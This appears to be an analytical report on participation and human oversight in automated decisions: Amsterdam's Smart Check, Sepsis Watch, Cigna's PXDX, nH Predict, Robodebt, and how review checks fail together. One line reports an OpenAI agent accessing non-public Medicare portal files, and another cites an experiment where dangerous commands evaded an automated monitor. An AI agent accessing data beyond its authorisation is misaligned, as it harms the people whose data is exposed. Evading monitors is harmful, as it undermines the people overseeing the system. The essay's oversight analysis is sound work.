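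The city ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. On the test data, the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that a different gap grew, with the new version even more likely than the old one to wrongly flag full-time parents.

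Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the correction might also hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. The city nevertheless considered the results good enough for a live trial.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications. Elected city councillors had learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development.

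According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model also mostly increased the number of investigations, with little improvement in how often they found something. One likely reason for the increase is that more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city could have reduced investigations by raising the score at which the model flagged someone, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

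The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable to the model. It reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, wrongly flagging fewer people, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures, whereas Lighthouse Reports published results that city staff had calculated for Lighthouse from the real data. Neither the city nor Lighthouse had a proper comparison between the model and caseworkers. Staff checked the applications that the model flagged, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model had replaced the caseworkers' own screening, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications.

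The disagreement about bias may be smaller than it looks. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model wrongly flagged 9% of 800 men and 11% of 800 women. The rate for women is 22% higher, but with groups of this size the difference could easily be due to chance. A journalist who reported that the model had wrongly flagged more women and a statistician who called the evidence inconclusive would both be accurate.

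In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended that the city abandon Smart Check. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. Some staff had wanted about another year to improve it. The city council accepted Groot Wassink's decision the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

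### Did participation succeed?

The Participation Council had told the city to stop, and the city eventually did, partly for a reason the council had given. The outcome was good if judged only by whether a doubtful system stayed out of regular use.

It is much harder to show that the council's advice caused the alderman's decision, which came twenty months later. The bias tests, the disappointing pilot and de Zwart's recommendation all came in between, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes growing political pressure. The developers had known since the first tests that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. The city might well have made the same decision without consulting the council.

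The council's influence on the design is better documented, because the developers removed variables it had objected to. But there is no sign that this made the model fair. Following the council's advice in March 2022 would have spared the nearly 1,600 applicants whom the pilot exposed to the model.

Stopping the project also didn't make welfare screening fair. Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers do the screening, although its own test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times, according to Pulitzer Center.

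A veto would have made the council's influence easy to see. But the city measured its caseworkers' bias while developing Smart Check, and might never have done so if the council had ended the project in March 2022. A well-designed veto might therefore have stopped the model while requiring the city to finish testing its existing process.

Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, and other advocates on the council also wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of applicants, problems that no version of Smart Check could solve. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. If officials had consulted recipients before choosing the problem, they might have built that instead.

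### When frontline staff take part

Duke University Hospital kept Sepsis Watch, a system that its frontline staff helped design. It estimates which emergency department patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how doctors and nurses worked with data scientists on the model, the screen and the workflow before the hospital introduced the system in 2018.

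Hospital staff often ignore automatic alerts because they get so many. The Duke team instead had a specialist nurse watch the list of high-risk patients and phone the doctor responsible. The doctor decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis, and the nurse followed up on the treatment.

*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how nurses learned to read a patient's chart before calling the doctor, to judge when a busy doctor could talk, and to phrase a warning so that the doctor would listen. The system depended on this work, much of which was not in the original plan. The nurses therefore kept contributing to the system long after the design meetings.

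We can't isolate the effect of participation in Duke's introduction of Sepsis Watch, because one hospital got a new model, screen, nursing role and training at about the same time. If fewer patients died afterwards, the cause could be any of these, or a change in the patients. A better test would give the same model to 20 hospitals and let staff redesign the workflow in a randomly chosen ten. It still wouldn't measure the effect of involving patients, who had a much smaller part than staff in the Duke project.

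Research on user participation in ordinary business software covers far more projects. He and King (2008) combined 82 studies in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* and concluded that participation was minimally to moderately beneficial, with stronger effects on attitudes and behaviour than on productivity. By convention, a correlation of about 0.1 is small and one of about 0.3 is moderate. Even at 0.3, differences in participation would statistically account for only 9% of the variation in results.

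In *A Systematic Review on the Relationship Between User Involvement and System Success*, Bano and Zowghi (2015) sorted 87 studies by their conclusions. In 52 of them, involving users contributed to a system's success. The effect was negative in 12 and unclear in 23. The count doesn't show how large the benefits were, and studies with a positive result may have been easier to publish.

Many of these studies are surveys that ask the same people how much they took part and how well the project went. Someone who likes the finished software may remember having more influence than she did. Success can also lead to participation, since a project that is going well attracts willing participants. The users are mostly employees, so "success" often means that they are satisfied or use the software. A claims examiner could be satisfied with software that helps her deny claims faster, even if it serves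 claimants badly.

### When participation is a formality

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate without giving them any power over it. They also note that people already do much unpaid work for machine learning, for example by labelling pictures to prove to a website that they are human. An insurer that asks sick members to test its agent for free would add to that work.

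Participation may also involve the wrong people. Amsterdam's audit office found that officials strikingly often invited organisations instead of residents to take part in city plans, and rarely explained why they had left residents out, according to the newspaper report *Rekenkamer kritisch* (Wagemakers and Hielkema, 2022). Organisations are easier to reach and know the rules, but the head of a patients' charity, for example, may never have had a claim refused.

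The most serious criticism is that officials may consult people about a decision they have already made. This is partly true of Smart Check. The city did change the model in response to the council. But when the council objected that the city shouldn't process so much personal data for this purpose at all, the city responded by taking extra care to show that it used the data responsibly.

The usual reply is that organisations can prevent this by giving participants binding influence and publishing a response to each demand. A published response would at least have made the mismatch over personal data obvious. Some evidence for binding influence comes from outside AI. In *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil*, Gonçalves (2014) found that cities that let residents help decide how to spend part of the budget spent a larger share of their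 money on sanitation and health, and that infant mortality fell. The cities weren't chosen at random, so those that adopted the policy may have differed in other ways, but the study measured the results for residents as well as the changes in spending.

Published information also has to stay accurate. The *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register marks the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists better judgment of applications than staff as one of the model's advantages. A welfare applicant who read only that page would not learn why the city stopped using it.

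A participatory body needs some protection from the organisation it advises. Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council's legal basis in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that had found the system wasn't working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, so it doesn't show that the city was punishing its critics. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's (2025) rules for a new Advisory Council, the city's executive appoints half of the committee that proposes replacement members. The rules also bar former members of the Participation Council, which may bring in new views but excludes the people who remember Smart Check best.

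### What a test on agents would need

The 2025 and 2026 workshops on AI agents can help a designer decide what to build, but they didn't track an agent's mistakes after deployment.

The invented insurer could do that for a single rule, with the same kind of randomised trial it would use to test a repaired agent. Suppose its panel wants the agent to phone a clinic before proposing a denial for missing records. The trial covers small clinics, where the insurer wrongly denies 4% of valid claims. If phoning halves that rate to 2%, the insurer needs about 1,140 valid claims with the phone rule and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Small clinics send it 1,800 valid claims a month, so the trial would take less than six weeks.

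This would show whether the panel's rule works, but an engineer might have thought of phoning the clinic without a panel. To test participation itself, a regulator would have to compare whole design processes. It could recruit 20 insurers that are about to introduce claims agents, require a randomly chosen ten to share decisions with a panel, and compare wrong denials a year later. The other ten would need the same budget for improving their agents, or the test might measure only the effect of spending more money. With so few insurers, the regulator would probably miss a modest benefit.

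## What do failures in insurance and public services show?

The best-documented failures involve systems much simpler than an AI agent. Cigna, a US health insurer, used fixed rules to select claims for denial. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a model, nH Predict, to estimate how long patients will need nursing care, and patients are suing over it. Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic to bill welfare recipients for debts that many of them didn't owe.

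| Question | Cigna | nH Predict | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the organisation automate? | Finding claims to deny | Predicting the length of a stay | Calculating debts |
| What kind of system was it? | Fixed rules | Predictive model | Fixed rules |
| Who could intervene beforehand? | The insurer's doctors | The insurer's doctors and care coordinators | In many cases, nobody |
| What did they check? | Not the patient's file, according to former staff | Disputed in court | Mostly whether the recipient had supplied proof |
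| Who could object? | Patients, by appealing | Patients, by appealing | Recipients, staff, lawyers and a tribunal |
| How did the problem, or alleged problem, come to light? | Journalists obtained company records | Journalists investigated and patients sued | Recipients went to court |

### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed the tests and treatments it would accept for particular illnesses. Software compared claims with the list and picked out mismatches, and a Cigna doctor signed the denials in batches. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the denials without opening patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

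Company records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending four minutes on each claim would have taken 20,000 hours, which is about 60 doctors working full time for those two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PXDX lets doctors reject claims without examining them. In *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, published by the trade outlet Becker's, a spokesperson said the system speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings. Cigna also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. ProPublica couldn't establish how many claims PXDX approves. A large number would support Cigna's account of the system's purpose, but it wouldn't show that doctors had examined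 the 300,000 claims they denied.

PXDX also changed which claims were worth denying. A denial reviewed by a nurse and a doctor could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. Batch signing removed most of that cost. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead it to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, and it added the test. It also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, or about 890 appeals a year for the nerve test.

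Nick van Terheyden was one of the few who persisted. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, although it had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. As a physician, van Terheyden was unusually well placed to argue his case.

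In July 2023, patients filed a class action in California alleging that Cigna had broken a state law requiring it to examine claims individually (Associated Press, 2023). The patients' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) cites ProPublica for the 1.2-second figure, so it isn't separate evidence. Cigna was still fighting the case in late September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of the industry in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

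### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Some patients who leave hospital need several weeks in a skilled nursing facility. The nH Predict tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long that stay will last.

The lawsuit's lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. They also allege that it disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the projections, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

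InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an earlier report by the health news site STAT on internal documents in which managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. For a 20-day projection, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to an average across patients, staff could extend one patient's stay, but they would have to shorten someone else's to compensate.

naviHealth told STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, that the tool is a guide and doesn't determine coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives more detail. Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but can't deny it. Only physicians may issue a denial based on medical necessity, and the company maintains that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

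Coordinators do use the predictions to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs the facility. This could affect coverage even if UnitedHealth's account is entirely accurate. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly ending a patient's stay, a patient reviewed four times would face a risk of about 19%, compared with 5% for an equally ill patient reviewed once. A physician might judge every file carefully without noticing that one patient had been scheduled for more reviews than the other.

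### What the reversal rates measure

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that the company knew this (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients allegedly appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The number of wrong denials among the other 99,800 would be unknown.

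*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), has better data on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The reversal rate was 97% for appealed denials that naviHealth had issued.

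Out of every 1,000 denials by all 19 insurers, about 180 led to an appeal and 171 to a reversal. If a reversal means that the denial was wrong, at least 17% of all denials were wrong. The true share could be far higher, because nobody reviewed the other 820 again. Patients may have appealed mainly when they had a strong case, and some may have won by sending documents that the first reviewer never had.

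These figures don't measure nH Predict's error rate. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the tool for advance approvals in May 2023, more than a year before the month the inspector general studied. If that is right, the 97% points to problems with naviHealth's staff and procedures rather than its model. Medicare's rules already required a suitably qualified professional to review each medical-necessity denial, yet the insurers reversed nearly every denial that someone challenged.

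Connole reports that the insurers' association, AHIP, accused the inspector general of ignoring wide variations in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. Those variations could justify closer checks on requests, but they don't explain why insurers so often reversed their decisions.

### Where the nH Predict case stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealthcare because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims continue. The insurer's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, so the main question now is whether they did.

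In March, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, including whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff, and what its internal AI Review Board did. It doesn't have to disclose the source code, data or rules. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how managers wanted staff to use the predictions, but they won't be able to test the model.

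The order covers documents going back to 2017, before UnitedHealth used nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare practices before and after. A US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. But naviHealth took over much of this review work in July 2019, and its staff, its procedures and nH Predict all changed the process. The rise alone can't show which of these was responsible.

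UnitedHealth denied the allegations again on 4 September 2026 in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), which notes that the court hasn't certified a class. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to seek certification and put the earliest trial at about 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the court has since extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose further changes, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The court has not decided whether nH Predict caused anyone to lose coverage.

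### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government system compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the figures didn't match and the recipient didn't supply proof such as payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights she claims benefits. Averaging her A$13,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits.

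Before Robodebt, a government officer normally investigated the mismatch and could ask the employer for pay records. The scheme removed much of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Putting an officer back at the end of the process wouldn't necessarily have helped. An officer who checked only the software's arithmetic would have approved the student's debt. She would have needed the payslips and the authority to reject averaging as proof.

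Several people objected. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averaged income in this way didn't comply with the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with the head of her department in 2017. In March of that year, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't change the scheme or appeal the ruling. An appeal might have produced a ruling with wider effect. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients were unlikely to hear about them.

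The Australian government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared one recipient's debt unlawful. In a later class action, the court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, affecting some 433,000 people. Amsterdam's alderman cancelled Smart Check after a pilot because he couldn't rule out discrimination, whereas Australian officials kept relying on averaging alone for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

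Robodebt had several safeguards that people recommend for AI, including legal review, experienced staff and a right of appeal. These safeguards exposed the fault early, but the departments running the scheme could ignore the lawyers and staff, and could lose an individual appeal without fixing the rule for everyone else. Similarly, if the insurer's panel of members and examiners reports a bad rule for its claims agent, someone outside the claims department needs the power to stop the agent from applying that rule.

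### Two cases from 2026

The US government is testing AI in Medicare's approval process through WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a programme that began in six states in January 2026. Private technology companies use AI and other software to review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. The rules allow only a licensed clinician to decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria, as California's SB 1120 does for private plans.

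The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, pays each company a share of the money that Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of its work. The clinician works for a company that can earn more when she refuses a request. The adjustment could offset that incentive if it penalises wrong refusals heavily enough. Requiring clinicians to be licensed won't offset it alone, since licensed doctors also signed Cigna's batch denials.

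To find out whether WISeR's reviewers are careful, CMS would need independent clinicians to re-decide a sample of refusals, because the number of refusals doesn't show this. It would also have to count patients who gave up before they got an answer.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. Discovery and notification were both delayed, and a hearing followed in October.

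Delays in discovering a mistake and delays in disclosing it need different remedies. Suppose the invented insurer's claims agent sends a member's medical history to the wrong clinic. Better monitoring would help the insurer find out sooner, and a legal deadline would make it tell the member sooner. But a deadline that starts only when the insurer discovers the mistake doesn't encourage it to look. Under the GDPR, for example, an organisation generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator. Until someone discovers the mistake, no supervisor can limit the damage and the member can't complain.

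### The moral crumple zone

When one of these systems fails, the person whose name is on the decision may take the blame for choices that others made. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

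One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. When an indicator light went out, operators thought a valve had closed. The light only showed that the control system had sent the command to close it, and the valve was still open. Public accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the information they had in the control room was misleading.

The claims examiner could easily end up in the same position. Her screen shows that the agent emailed the clinic but not that the email bounced. She has four minutes for the file and approves the denial. When the member wins an appeal, the insurer's log shows the examiner's name and approval time, but not who designed the screen or set the quota.

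A person in this position can still be partly to blame. Cigna's doctors could have refused to sign denials they hadn't examined. But they hadn't written the PXDX list, and Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. The doctors and Cigna therefore share responsibility, and blaming only the doctors would leave the list and the scorecards in place.

The insurer can use seeded errors to divide responsibility more fairly. It could show 20 examiners the same wrong denial on the same screen, with the same four minutes to review it. If 18 approve it, the insurer should fix the screen or the workload instead of disciplining the examiner who happened to receive the real case. If only two approve it, those two may need training. The insurer should run this test regularly, not just after a serious mistake, when examiners will be looking for that error.

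### Why a second check may add little

Suppose an automated reviewer misses 20% of the claims agent's wrong denials, and so does a human examiner. It is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that only 4% get past both. That is correct only if the two checks fail independently. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses, given that the first missed})$$

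The last term is 20% if the checks are independent, but otherwise it can be anything up to 100%. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the dangerous commands that the automated check missed were also harder for people to spot.

Differences in how hard errors are to catch are enough to cause this. Suppose 800 of 1,000 wrong denials contain a clear error, such as a misread date, and each check misses 5% of these. The other 200 have a hidden cause, such as an outdated clinic address, and each check misses 80% of them.

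| | Clear errors | Hidden errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Number that each check misses | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Number that both miss | 2 | 128 | 130 |

Each check misses 20% of wrong denials overall, but 13% get past both, more than three times the 4% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates. This happens even though the checks are independent within each column. With a third check of the same kind, just over 100 wrong denials would still get through, compared with eight if the overall miss rates could be multiplied.

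The insurer would do better with a second check that finds different errors. If it called the clinic instead, and the call missed 20% of clear and hidden errors alike, the call would be no more accurate overall than the check it replaced. But the number of wrong denials that get past both checks would fall from 130 to 40. Even if the call missed 30% of each kind, only 60 would get through. A less accurate check can therefore be more useful if it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first.

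One check can also influence the other. If the examiner's screen shows that the automated reviewer has approved a denial, automation bias may lead her to look less closely. The insurer can hide that result until she has decided. Influence from the organisation itself is harder to remove. Van Terheyden's first appeal went to another doctor at Cigna, who upheld the denial, and only a reviewer from outside the company reversed it.

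The insurer can measure the dependence by sending the same 200 planted errors through each check separately. If each check misses 40, about eight errors should get past both if their misses are independent. If 30 get past both, the combined miss rate is 15%, and the insurer could use those 30 cases to decide what kind of check to add.
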